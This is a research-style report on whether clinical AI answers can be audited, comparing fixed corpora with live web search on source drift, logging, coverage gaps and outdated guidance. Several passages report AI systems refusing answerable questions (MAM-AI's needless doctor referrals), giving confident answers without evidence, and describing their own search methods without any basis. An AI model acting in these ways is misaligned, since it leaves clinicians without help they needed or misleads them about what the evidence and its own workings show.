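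It is unclear how many systems keep such records. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG in health care but did not count how many reported a corpus version or kept logs. It found that studies described their systems unevenly, and it warned that two similar-looking systems may behave differently because of unreported differences in the corpus or index. Only 3 of the 157 studies covered real-world deployment or monitoring afterward, when a hospital would need to reconstruct the evidence behind an answer.

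### How often web sources disappear or change

Links usually work on the day of the answer, but problems arise later. When *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) collected 618 sources that ChatGPT had cited for 100 health questions, only three failed to open.

In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) used an automated program in October 2026 to request 4,795 web pages cited in ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of experts' questions with answers and sources. The success code came back for 52.1% of them. Some of the other pages were gone, but many had blocked the program. Even a success code doesn't guarantee that the original content is still there, because a site may redirect visitors to its homepage when an article has disappeared.

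A page can also stay online but no longer support the claim that cites it. Zhang put this silent drift at 5.8%. The figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had treated every page that returned a success code as real content, because some of those pages were robot checks or empty page frames, which don't contain the evidence either. Automated audits that don't exclude such pages will greatly overstate how much the web has changed.

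About a quarter of the pages (25.7%) blocked Zhang's simple automated program, and only about 40% both loaded and gave it usable content. A person with an ordinary browser would do better, so these figures measure the difficulty of auditing by machine more than the loss of pages. But the difficulty affects medical sources in particular. Four sites, including Springer, BioMed Central and MDPI, produced two thirds of the block pages and robot checks that came with a success code.

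Older studies found far more change. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) summarizes research from 2014 finding that a fifth of links in scholarly work had decayed, and research from 2016 finding that more than 75% of cited web pages had changed since the citation. The gap between 75% and 5.8% probably comes largely from what the researchers counted, since most edits to a page don't affect the cited claim. The lower figure is more relevant to a reviewer checking whether a claim still has support, but any edit to the passage is a problem for a reviewer who needs the exact words the model received.

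Public web archives can fill some of the gaps. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) used the Wayback Machine to distinguish cited pages that had gone offline from addresses that had probably never existed. But the archive doesn't hold every page, and its nearest copy may date from months before or after the answer.

### Same question, different sources

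Running the search again doesn't recover the original sources either, even on the same day. Researchers usually measure this with an overlap score, which is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. If each answer cites five pages and they share two, there are eight distinct pages and the overlap is 25%.

Pu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 with web search 50 patients' questions, three times each. Across repeated answers to the same question, the cited pages overlapped by 17% to 18% on average and the cited websites by 39%. Each answer cited four or five pages, so two answers typically had about one page in common. When answers from the API were compared with answers from ChatGPT, the overlap fell to 10.9% for pages and 29.8% for websites.

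Google's AI Overviews vary at least as much. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared Overviews for the same search on different days. Only 0.24% of the pairs of Overviews cited an identical set of pages, and the average overlap was 15.7%. The searches were for trending topics, so some of the change reflects news, which would not affect a question about blood tests.

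Most of the variation elsewhere seems to come from chance rather than changes on the web. In *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, answers collected within 24 hours had source overlaps of 32% to 43%, about the same as for answers from different days. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) included 200 questions about multivitamins, asked once a day for nine days. The median overlap in cited websites was 29% for Gemini, 38% for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 50% for Perplexity. When the researchers repeated questions about running gear every ten minutes, the mix of cited sites kept shifting, although few of the pages can have changed in that time.

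Rerunning a question can return different sources, partly because the model writes its own search queries. *Ask Again* (2026) found that ChatGPT used the same query in every run in only 2 of 400 sets of repeated runs, while Perplexity did so in 298 of 400. The user's wording also matters. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that minor edits to a question reduced the similarity of an Overview's sources by 29% compared with rerunning it unchanged. A log that stores a tidied version of the doctor's question would therefore be a poor basis for a rerun.

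Even when a system uses only scholarly literature, a reviewer may not be able to recover an answer's references by repeating the query. Asta, a research assistant from the nonprofit Ai2, answers from scientific papers. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), researchers submitted the same queries twice. For one query, 21 of the 22 original references appeared again, but for another only 13 of 38 did.

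Repeated answers vary less in their advice than in their sources. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, and found the answers highly consistent in meaning. It measured consistency with software that compares texts as a whole, which could easily miss a changed dose. Pu and colleagues looked at the clinical content more directly. They found that repeated GPT-5.4 answers had about 62% of the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts they added in common, but far less overlap in their sources. This may be because the model writes much of each answer from memory, or because different pages agree.

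A rerun can give the same advice as the original search but draw on different pages, so an auditor could mistake it for a successful reconstruction. A rerun can also turn up evidence that the original search missed. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a single chatbot answer found an average of 39.2% of the studies included in reviews by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, while all the answers pooled together found 74.2%. A reviewer who saw an important trial in the rerun might wrongly conclude that the doctor's system had found it too.

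### Saving what the system read

An open-retrieval system can avoid most of these problems by saving each page when it retrieves it, along with the address, the time and a hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for text of any length, and changing a single digit in the text produces a completely different hash. If the saved page's hash matches the recorded one, a reviewer knows the copy hasn't changed since the system recorded the hash. The system has to keep the text as well, because a lost page can't be recovered from its hash.

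*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* stored the pages in its study along with SHA-256 hashes of their text. Some sites blocked its software, which also could not process PDFs, and many guidelines are published as PDFs. These obstacles mainly affect outsiders who have to fetch pages separately, since a product can save the text it has already retrieved.

Anyone who can alter a saved page may also be able to replace its hash. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, describes a standard defense. The system signs each record with a secret key, then links the records in a chain:

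new link = hash(previous link + new record)

Changing the fortieth record changes the fortieth link and every link after it. If the hospital regularly receives a copy of the latest link, it can detect whether the maker later rewrites an earlier answer's record. But the chain can't show that the record was complete when it was first saved. If the software failed to save one of the pages, the chain will preserve the incomplete record.

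Alu's proposed framework applies similar ideas to clinical decision support. It stores patient data and full log entries in the hospital's own systems, and puts only their hashes on a ledger shared by authorized institutions. It also logs every update to the corpus, so a reviewer could see what the corpus contained on a given day. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The system retrieves the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline, recommends 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, and logs the question, the passage and a hash of the reasoning.

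The sample log entry has fields for the time, user, session, question, hashed patient data, retrieved documents, chain of reasoning and final output. It has none for the full prompt or the model's version and settings, although Alu mentions logging model updates elsewhere in the paper. Without those fields, a reviewer could see which guideline the system used but might not be able to tell whether a later model would make the same mistake. The chain of reasoning can record which sentence the system attached to each claim, but not whether that sentence influenced the claim. Nobody has built the framework, so its speed and reliability are unknown.

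### What saved pages don't solve

Storage is probably the smallest remaining obstacle. A service that answered a million questions a day, about OpenEvidence's reported traffic, and saved ten 50-kilobyte pages per answer would store 500 gigabytes a day, or roughly 180 terabytes a year. Many answers would use the same pages, and the hashes would identify duplicates, so the total should be much lower. A fixed corpus would take even less space, about 78 gigabytes for 52 weekly copies of the StatPearls archive.

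Copyright is a harder problem. A publisher that owns its text, as UpToDate's does, can keep every old version. The maker of a system that retrieves journal articles from the web may have no right to store them for years or to show them to an outside auditor. It could instead keep only a hash of each article, which an auditor with a subscription could check against the publisher's current copy. But the check would fail after any change to the text, even a corrected typing error, and wouldn't show what had changed. Makers of closed systems could also have trouble if they license content under a contract that requires them to delete it when the license ends.

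Developers who use another company's search tool may receive only a page's address and title, not its text. They would then have to fetch the page again, and the request could be blocked or return a newer version.

A reviewer needs the question and patient details, but privacy limits what either kind of system can log about them. Kao proposes records of equal size because even the size of an ordinary log entry can reveal, for example, that it contains a long clinical note. Hashing patient details, as Alu suggests, hides them from a casual reader, but someone could discover a hashed blood pressure by trying every plausible value unless the system adds a secret to the data before hashing. The reviewer would also need the original value from the patient's record, since the hash can only confirm it.

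Hidden ranking in web search is the clearest reason that evidence is easier to reconstruct from a closed corpus. According to Google's documentation, quoted in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), its AI search features may run "multiple related searches across subtopics and data sources" for one question. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Gemini doesn't report its search queries, according to *Ask Again*, and Perplexity doesn't mark which of its listed sources it cited. Even with a perfect copy of the retrieved pages, a reviewer can't tell which other pages were candidates or why the search engine left them out.

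### One answer, three audit records

Suppose a doctor asks on May 14, 2026, which blood tests a patient needs after a gastric bypass 14 months earlier, and the answer recommends testing every six months. In November 2027, the hospital wants to know why. Under any design, the log should contain the doctor's exact words, the patient details, the search query, the complete prompt, the model's dated version and settings, and the answer as the doctor saw it. A chain of hashes like Kao's could protect all of this. The rest of the record depends on the design, as in these invented entries:

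| | Frozen snapshot | Corpus with versioned records | Live search with saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | StatPearls archive of March 2, 2025; bariatric surgery article, piece 3 | Society guideline, second edition; record version 4; sentence on second-year testing | Society web page; address; retrieved May 14, 2026, at 09:12; full saved text |
| Check for changes | Hash of the archive | Hash of record version 4 | Hash of the saved page |
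| Evidence sent to the model | Pieces 3, 7, 1 and 4, in that order | Five record numbers and versions, in ranked order | Extracts from three saved pages, in order |
| Search method | Index and settings saved with the archive | Index and settings as of May 14 | Queries sent; the engine's ranking is unknown |
| Can the reviewer read the original wording? | Yes, in the archive, though the live article may differ | Yes, and can compare it with later versions | Yes, even if the page has gone |
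| Can the reviewer repeat the search? | Yes | Yes, if the maker kept the old index | No |

From any of the three records, a reviewer could see where the six-month interval came from, or that none of the passages contained it. But suppose the hospital asks why the answer left out vitamin A. With either closed design, the reviewer could repeat the search and might find the missing passage in sixth place, just below the cutoff. With the live search, the reviewer could confirm that the saved pages didn't mention vitamin A, but couldn't tell whether a better page had been available that morning.

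## What happens when the fixed corpus lacks the answer?

A reviewer who repeats the search may also find nothing. If no passage in the saved corpus mentions vitamin A after a gastric bypass, the hospital still doesn't know whether anyone has studied the question or whether the system's maker left out the document that answers it. An empty search result has three possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

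| Cause of the gap | How an auditor can tell | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| No such evidence exists | Searches inside and outside the corpus both find nothing | New research, or expert opinion labeled as such |
| The evidence exists, but the corpus doesn't include it | A search of the corpus finds nothing, but a search outside it succeeds | Adding the document |
| The corpus includes it, but the system didn't retrieve it | A search of the corpus finds the passage, and the log shows that the model never received it | A better search or ranking step |

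The absence of evidence is the hardest thing to establish, because a search can miss evidence that exists. Some curated references fill gaps in the evidence themselves. BMJ Best Practice, for example, gives expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal, as Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*.

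The doctor usually can't tell the causes apart, because any of them can lead to a refusal, a vague answer, or a confident answer the model wrote from memory.

### Refusals are a poor guide to gaps

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) measured both the gaps in one closed system's corpus and the system's refusals to answer, and the two did not match. MAM-AI is a research prototype, an offline phone app that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar using 87 guideline documents. To find out what the corpus contained, Ren pooled the top 20 passages from each of seven search programs. The pool held something relevant for 96.5% of 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, and a complete, specific passage for 89.4%.

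With its original instructions, the app's model told the user to see a doctor, instead of giving first-line treatment, in 32.7% of the cases. Ren found no complete passage for only 10.6% of the cases, so gaps in the corpus can't explain most of those refusals. New instructions cut the refusal rate to 3.2%, which means the app must have answered at least 7% of the cases without a complete passage. Ren reports that answers tended to be vague when the corpus lacked the right passage, but a nurse reading a vague answer has no way to know that the passage was missing.

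Stronger models also have trouble recognizing missing evidence. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 systems investigate 750 questions about patients in a hospital database, with web search off. The systems could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". When one of the last two was correct, they answered yes or no 21.3% to 55.3% of the time, depending on the system. The opposite mistake, deferring when the record settled the question, was less common in every system, at 7.3% to 16.5%.

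In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled, so the record couldn't show whether it was infected. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them treated the missing test as negative and reported that infection had been ruled out.

An auditor also cannot rely on a system's explanation for deferring. When the systems in this test reported a lack of data, they were right only 46% to 67% of the time. These figures are for patient records, not medical literature. A panel of three AI models also decided most of the answers counted as correct, though clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 they checked.

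A refusal message may not give the cause. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a system that answers from a single guideline and returns "Insufficient guideline evidence for this question" when it refuses. That message would fit all three causes. The reasons for UpToDate Expert AI's refusals in the NYU Langone study are just as unclear.

### The liver-injury study

A strict rule can make models refuse consistently, but whether they refuse correctly depends on the evidence they receive. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed both in *Confident but unsupported*, for which they asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, the risk that each of 47 drugs would injure the liver. Twenty-two were older drugs whose status was already recorded in reference databases, and 25 were recent or little known.

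Each model rated every drug three times from memory and three times using a packet of evidence, for a total of 1,410 responses. The packets contained titles and abstracts from PubMed, a free index of medical research, along with a count of the records that dealt directly with liver injury from the drug. For the 38 drugs with a count of zero, the prompt included an instruction to abstain or give an uncertain answer, and not to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of low risk.

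| Model | Abstained from memory (38 drugs without direct evidence) | Abstained with the packet (same 38 drugs) | Gave a definite risk category (9 drugs with direct evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% | 25.9% |

The 100% figures mainly show that the models followed an instruction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't show that a model can recognize missing evidence without help. In a follow-up, however, DeepSeek and Qwen also abstained much more often than they did from memory when the packet included the abstracts without labels for the type of evidence. Even with the rule, none of the models abstained on the nine drugs with direct evidence, although Qwen usually called their risk uncertain.

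When answering from memory, every model gave a confident low-risk rating at least once to a drug that the reference databases link to liver injury. With the packets, only Qwen did this, once. The ratings from memory may still have been medically reasonable. Two experts reviewed 24 of the low-risk answers, and one considered every rating reasonable. The other accepted 22 but flagged three answers as too reassuring, including a high-confidence risk score of zero for the blood-pressure drug aliskiren.

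Across the five models, 477 of the responses based on packets cited papers, and every cited paper was in the packet.

Shi and colleagues then checked the packets by searching PubMed again for all 47 drugs and reviewing 78 records that the packets might have missed. Eighteen of these were direct evidence of liver injury, and they covered five drugs for which the packets had none. The packets had therefore contained 13 of the 31 records of direct evidence (42%), covering 9 of the 14 drugs that had any (64%). These figures are probably too high, because the second search also covered only titles and abstracts, not full papers, drug labels or reports of side effects.

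All five models had abstained every time on those five drugs, a total of 75 abstentions. Each abstention was correct under the rules, and an auditor with the packet and the prompt could have confirmed it. But a doctor who took an abstention to mean that nobody had reported liver injury from the drug would have been wrong. Two experts endorsed all 15 abstentions they reviewed, but they had instructions not to search the web, so they had little chance of noticing what the packets lacked.

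An answer can therefore be fully traceable to a corpus that lacks the relevant evidence. Checking its citations won't reveal the gap, and neither will replaying it, since a replay uses the same incomplete corpus. Someone has to search outside the corpus, as Shi and colleagues did.

Which cause applies here depends on how the corpus is defined. If the corpus is PubMed, it contained the missing records and the system failed to retrieve them. If the corpus is the packet, whoever assembled it left them out. A maker that describes its corpus as "the medical literature" can therefore have excellent nominal coverage and still give its model very little of the evidence.

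A corpus can also lack an answer because of how its sources were chosen. Shi and colleagues deliberately left the reference databases out of the packets because those databases held the answers they were testing for. When they added that information for 32 drugs and reran two of the models, neither model abstained on any of those drugs.

### How much do curated references cover?

Curated references do well on common questions. In a test described in *Straight to the point*, two pharmacists searched DynaMedex, a drug and disease reference that competes with UpToDate, for answers to 265 questions. The questions came from clinicians at an academic hospital, board review materials and DynaMedex's own search data. At least one pharmacist found an answer to 259 of them, or 98%.

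For 18 questions, though, only one of the two trained searchers found it, three times the number for which neither did. A similar problem may explain an older result from the Netherlands. Hoogendam, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2008), in *Answers to Questions Posed During Daily Patient Care*, observed 70 hospital doctors and found that UpToDate answered their questions more often than PubMed did. PubMed is far larger, but the doctors may not have been able to find the right papers in it.

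Software has the same difficulty, as Kim and colleagues found with their corpus of medical texts. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a test on German guidelines for neurovascular disease, identified failed retrieval as the main reason for wrong answers. Even with access to the guidelines, GPT-4o-mini answered only 57.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.0% without them. The three passages that the MAM-AI app used included a complete one for 70.4% of queries in a separate test set. For everyday questions, then, a missing passage is more likely to result from a failed search than from a gap in the corpus.

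That is less likely to be true of rare diseases. Pavan, Rommel and colleagues wrote in *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Rare Diseases* (2017) that guidelines for these diseases are scarce, vary in quality and may be hard to find through internet searches. A closed corpus of guidelines will therefore have little to include, and an open search may miss what exists. There seems to be no count like DynaMedex's for rare diseases, so the size of the gap is unknown.

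Developers can reduce the gaps in a fixed corpus by including other kinds of evidence. *Demo: Guide-RAG* (2025) reports that, in a question-answering system for long COVID, adding systematic reviews to guidelines widened coverage without adding the noise of an unfiltered literature search.

The best available evidence on new drugs comes from the 25 recent or little-known drugs in the liver-injury study. With the packets, the models abstained on 92% to 100% of these drugs, compared with 8% to 49% from memory. A closed system that followed such a rule would often give no answer about a new drug's effect on the liver, which is frustrating for a doctor who has to prescribe it but probably better than a guess.

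Guidelines from outside the United States are another weak point. *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman. Eleven clinicians asked about ten common conditions, starting each question with their institution and country. They rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. But most references came from the United States, none were from the Global South, and the sources didn't change with the clinician's location. For a child with a fever in Kenya, OpenEvidence did not include malaria among the possible diagnoses.

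This small study from mid-2025 tested only one system, and its authors rated the answers themselves. Outsiders can't search OpenEvidence's index, so they can't tell whether the problem is that it lacks Kenyan guidelines or that the ranking step put American papers above them.

Web search helps only modestly with this problem. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice and wrote 731 cases where their recommendations differ. Web search raised Gemini models' adherence to the international recommendations by 4.2 percentage points. On the main set of cases, which came from the US edition, the average gain was 0.8 points. Even with search, the models did far worse than when they were given the relevant guideline directly. For a hospital outside the US, adding the right national guidelines to a closed corpus may do more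 good than opening the system to the web.

### Does a known boundary make omissions easier to audit?

The advantage of a fixed corpus is that it is finite. Before releasing a product, its maker can measure the corpus's gaps as Ren did, then publish the result and repeat the check after every update, which nobody can do for the web.

The same study of liver injury also supports the case for open search. Shi and colleagues could not have discovered the missing records by examining the packets, so they had to go back to PubMed. A fixed corpus lets a reviewer prove that a document was absent, but not that the absence mattered, and its editors may share the blind spot that caused it. A live search might find the Kenyan malaria guideline or the case report that no editor thought to include.

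An open system has a limited chance of finding evidence that the fixed corpus lacks, since a single chatbot answer missed, on average, most of the studies in the Cochrane reviews. Its failure to find evidence is therefore also weak proof that none exists.

On balance, omissions are easier to audit in a fixed corpus, because an auditor can search the open literature at any time and compare the results with a preserved corpus. But this only works if someone does the outside search. Otherwise, a closed system's gaps can go unnoticed for years and affect every doctor who asks the same question. An open search that happens to find the right paper may also help a patient more than a clear record of why a closed system missed it.

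### What a system can do instead of refusing

Some designs try to get both benefits by starting with a fixed corpus and using a fallback when it has no answer. The choice of fallback greatly affects how easy the system is to audit.

The least auditable option is to answer from the model's own memory. An eye-care system described in *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) does this when it finds no relevant guideline page, and it logs that it answered without one. A blood-cancer system described in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* does the same if its searches of past cases and published research both fail, and it flags the missing evidence in the output's metadata with a reason such as "no sources". An auditor can use these records to see which answers had no source, but not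 to find where the model got them. The records don't help the doctor unless the warning also appears on the screen.

iatroX, a British reference tool, widens its search in stages. *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (2025) explains that it first retrieves up to 15 passages from core guidelines and calculates a confidence score from how closely they match the question in meaning. If the score is low, it extends the search to published research, and if the score stays low, it declines to answer. This keeps a document behind every answer. The weakness is the score, because a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. A paragraph about the right drug in the right disease would probably score well even if it didn't give the dose.

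DrugClaw normally answers drug questions from a closed registry of sources such as FDA labels and PubMed, but it searches the live web when that evidence is insufficient. After each attempt, a model rates the evidence's sufficiency from 0 to 1. If the score is still below 0.7 after two rounds, the system runs the web search and rewrites its answer using everything it has found. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this fallback in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*.

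The system fell back to web search on 894 of 3,772 drug questions (23.7%). Citations on those questions had a "faithfulness" score of 0.62 in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, compared with 0.88 on the rest. The score reflects whether a citation matches the reference answer's source or wording, not whether it influenced the model. The comparison is unfair to web search because the system used it only on questions where the registry search had already done poorly, and because the scoring favored the registry's own databases.

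Wang and colleagues say the registry was insufficient for these questions. But they wrote the questions from records in databases that the registry covers, so it should have contained the answers, except where the correct answer was "no data". Most of the 894 fallbacks therefore probably happened because the search missed the evidence or the model misjudged evidence it already had. Going to the web hid a fault in the search that the developers could have fixed.

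The fallback also added little accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of removing it by substituting answers from a simpler version of DrugClaw that never searches the web. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.7% on medical examination questions (about two of 751 questions) and from 69.3% to 67.8% on questions about research abstracts (about eight of 512). The fallback might help more with rare diseases or local guidelines, where the corpus is more likely to have a real gap, but these tests didn't focus on such questions.

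A system that falls back on a web search can remain auditable if its maker keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. The system could first state that it found no answer in its corpus, then give the web answer under a separate label, with a saved copy of each page. If it mixed both in one paragraph, a doctor could easily assume that the whole answer came from the curated sources, even if the citations were accurate. An allow-list could limit the web search to national guideline bodies and drug regulators.

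An editor could also use the log of fallbacks to improve the system, by searching the corpus by hand for each question that triggered one. If the corpus contains the passage, the search needs work, and if only the web has it, the editor could consider adding that document. At DrugClaw's fallback rate of 23.7%, a service that answered 10,000 questions a day would produce 2,370 such cases daily, so the editor would have to start with a sample.

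## How does a fixed corpus go out of date, and does live search avoid it?

A document that an editor adds to fill a gap starts to age immediately. For years, cardiologists often treated stable angina (predictable chest pain during exertion) by opening the narrowed artery with a stent. In 2007, the COURAGE trial found that adding stents to drug treatment did not prevent deaths or heart attacks in these patients, and the later ISCHEMIA trial had similar results. Stents can still relieve symptoms, but the evidence no longer supported using them routinely. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* uses this reversal to explain how clinical AI can give outdated answers. A closed-evidence system with a corpus from 2006 would contain neither trial.

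### How long guidance stays valid

Researchers measure how long medical guidance stays valid much as they measure how long patients survive. They record the time from publication until new evidence makes a document outdated, and estimate what share of documents is still valid after each year.

The best-known figures come from *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), which followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures from 1995 to 2005. A review counted as outdated if, for example, new trials changed the size of a main effect by at least half or revealed a harm that would affect a doctor's decision. Half the reviews were outdated within 5.5 years, 23% within two years, and 7% by the time they were published. Cardiovascular reviews went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

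Single recommendations may last longer. García and Sanabria reported in 2014 that, of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four. Of 35 handbooks for guideline writers, 14 advise a review within two to three years, according to *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline*, but writers find that schedule hard to keep. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* scored 76 cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024, and having an update procedure was among the lowest-scoring items.

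Guidance on a new disease expires much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week. The median lifespan was 739 days for all recommendations and 335 days for those about drugs. The study counted any update or withdrawal as expiry, including small edits to the wording, so some of the expired recommendations had never been clinically wrong. NICE took 29 days on average to publish an update after something triggered it.

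The most recent figures come from Bergamaschi and colleagues, who compared copies of the US edition of BMJ Best Practice from December 2025 and September 2026. In those nine months, editors revised 283 of the 354 topics, and 140 (40% of all topics) had a substantive clinical change, such as a new diagnostic threshold or a different first-choice drug. Topics change more often than recommendations do because each topic contains many recommendations. The comparison doesn't measure how long editors took to respond to each new trial or guideline. That delay determines how current a curated reference is, and there seem to be no recent measurements of it.

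### What a refresh schedule can achieve

These lifespans allow a rough estimate of how much of a corpus is outdated at any time. Suppose its documents expire at a constant rate of *r* per year, and the owner replaces every outdated document once every *T* years. If everything is current on the day of the refresh, a share e^(−*rt*) is still valid *t* years later. Averaging that share over the whole interval and subtracting it from 1 gives the average outdated share:

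outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

The 2007 study's half-life of 5.5 years gives *r* = ln 2 / 5.5, or about 0.126. The outdated share is then 6% with a yearly refresh and 17% with a refresh every three years. When *rT* is small, the outdated share is close to *rT*/2, so refreshing twice as often roughly halves it.

The table adds two shorter half-lives. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for reviews in fields that publish a lot of research. NICE's COVID-19 drug recommendations have the shortest half-life.

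| Half-life | Monthly refresh | Yearly refresh | Refresh every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 0.5% | 6% | 17% |
| 3 years | 1% | 11% | 28% |
| 335 days | 3% | 30% | 60% |

These are averages over the whole cycle. With a half-life of 5.5 years, the outdated share just before a three-yearly refresh would be 31%.

The estimate assumes a constant expiry rate, but the Spanish recommendations expired fastest in their first year, at 8%, and only about 4% of those still valid after three years expired in the fourth. Averaging the Spanish figures instead of using the formula gives an outdated share of 4% if the corpus is refreshed every year and about 11% if it is refreshed every three years. The estimate also assumes that doctors ask about fast-moving and slow-moving subjects equally often, but they may well look things up more when the advice has just changed.

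Assuming that every document is current on the day of the refresh causes a larger error. In the 2007 study, 7% of reviews were already outdated when published. Including them, while keeping the 5.5-year median, doubles the outdated share under a yearly refresh to about 12%. More frequent refreshes can't correct for these reviews, because even the newest available review is behind the evidence. Live search would find the same review, though it might also find the newer trials.

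The share of topics missing at least one substantive clinical change is a coarser measure, but the result is more worrying. If BMJ's topics kept changing at the pace of those nine months, that share would average 27% for a copy refreshed once a year. Most questions about those topics would still get a current answer, because most of the text would be the same. But a hospital with a frozen copy couldn't tell which answers were out of date without comparing its copy with the current edition.

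### Live search also finds old guidance

Live search can find a new guideline on the day it appears but may not rank it first. As Sensible Medicine's essay points out, a system that ranks documents by their similarity to the question would have found more papers in favor of stents than against them soon after COURAGE, because decades of research preceded the trial. This would happen in a large closed index as well as on the open web.

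A maker can correct for this by giving more weight to recent work, trials with strong designs and current guidelines. One reader of the essay asked OpenEvidence about its methods and posted the reply, which described a system that does all three. The description may be accurate, but a language model can produce a plausible account of its own search without having any record of how that search works. An auditor would need documentation from the company, or a test, to confirm it.

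Bergamaschi and colleagues ran such a test on seven of Google's smaller Gemini models. They wrote 630 patient cases around recommendations that BMJ had changed between the two editions, and graded the models' plans against the new version. With no documents, the models followed the new recommendation in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised BMJ topic added 15.0. When given the old topic, every model scored well below its result with no documents.

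For recommendations that have changed, an outdated corpus can be worse than none. Live search avoided that harm but provided less than a third of the benefit of the right document. The comparison puts search at some disadvantage, because BMJ's text was also the answer key, so a model could lose marks for following a reputable guideline that disagreed with it. The models also searched only once per case, whereas a system that searched repeatedly could check for a newer edition. Even so, live search clearly did not eliminate the old recommendations.

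Language models retain outdated recommendations from their training data. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from guideline revisions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible treatments or tests, and "I don't know". Answering from memory, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the other two 3%. Most of the wrong recommendations it chose had therefore once been correct. A doctor could easily miss such an error, especially if they trained under the old guideline.

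Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in the training text because fewer people have written about it yet. If so, a model trained on a new guideline can still give answers based on the old one.

Search tools had mixed effects on accuracy. With one set of tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, and with another it fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point in either direction. (GPT-5's starting score is higher here than in the first test, apparently because this calculation left out invalid and "I don't know" answers.) In one failure the researchers describe, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to conflict between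 the sources, which is plausible, but a single example can't establish it. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and newer ones may handle such conflicts better.

A live search can also miss the new study. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* compared single chatbot answers with the studies in 2026 Cochrane reviews. On average, ChatGPT found 63% of the studies, Claude 37% and Gemini 17%.

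### Retracted papers

A journal usually retracts, or withdraws, an article because of serious error or misconduct. The article generally stays online with a notice attached, but copies elsewhere may lack the notice, and a copy that a system saved before the retraction won't have it.

Models can't make up for a missing retraction notice by spotting bad research. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. Depending on the model, they answered that 82% to 88% of the articles had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles judged by title and abstract, so the models mostly treated any article as valid. Retraction happens after publication, so a system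 has to look up whether an article has been retracted.

Live search doesn't guarantee that a tool will recognize a retracted paper. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on childhood vaccination. For each article they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers, a summary of the article, whether a journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't answer all five correctly for any article.

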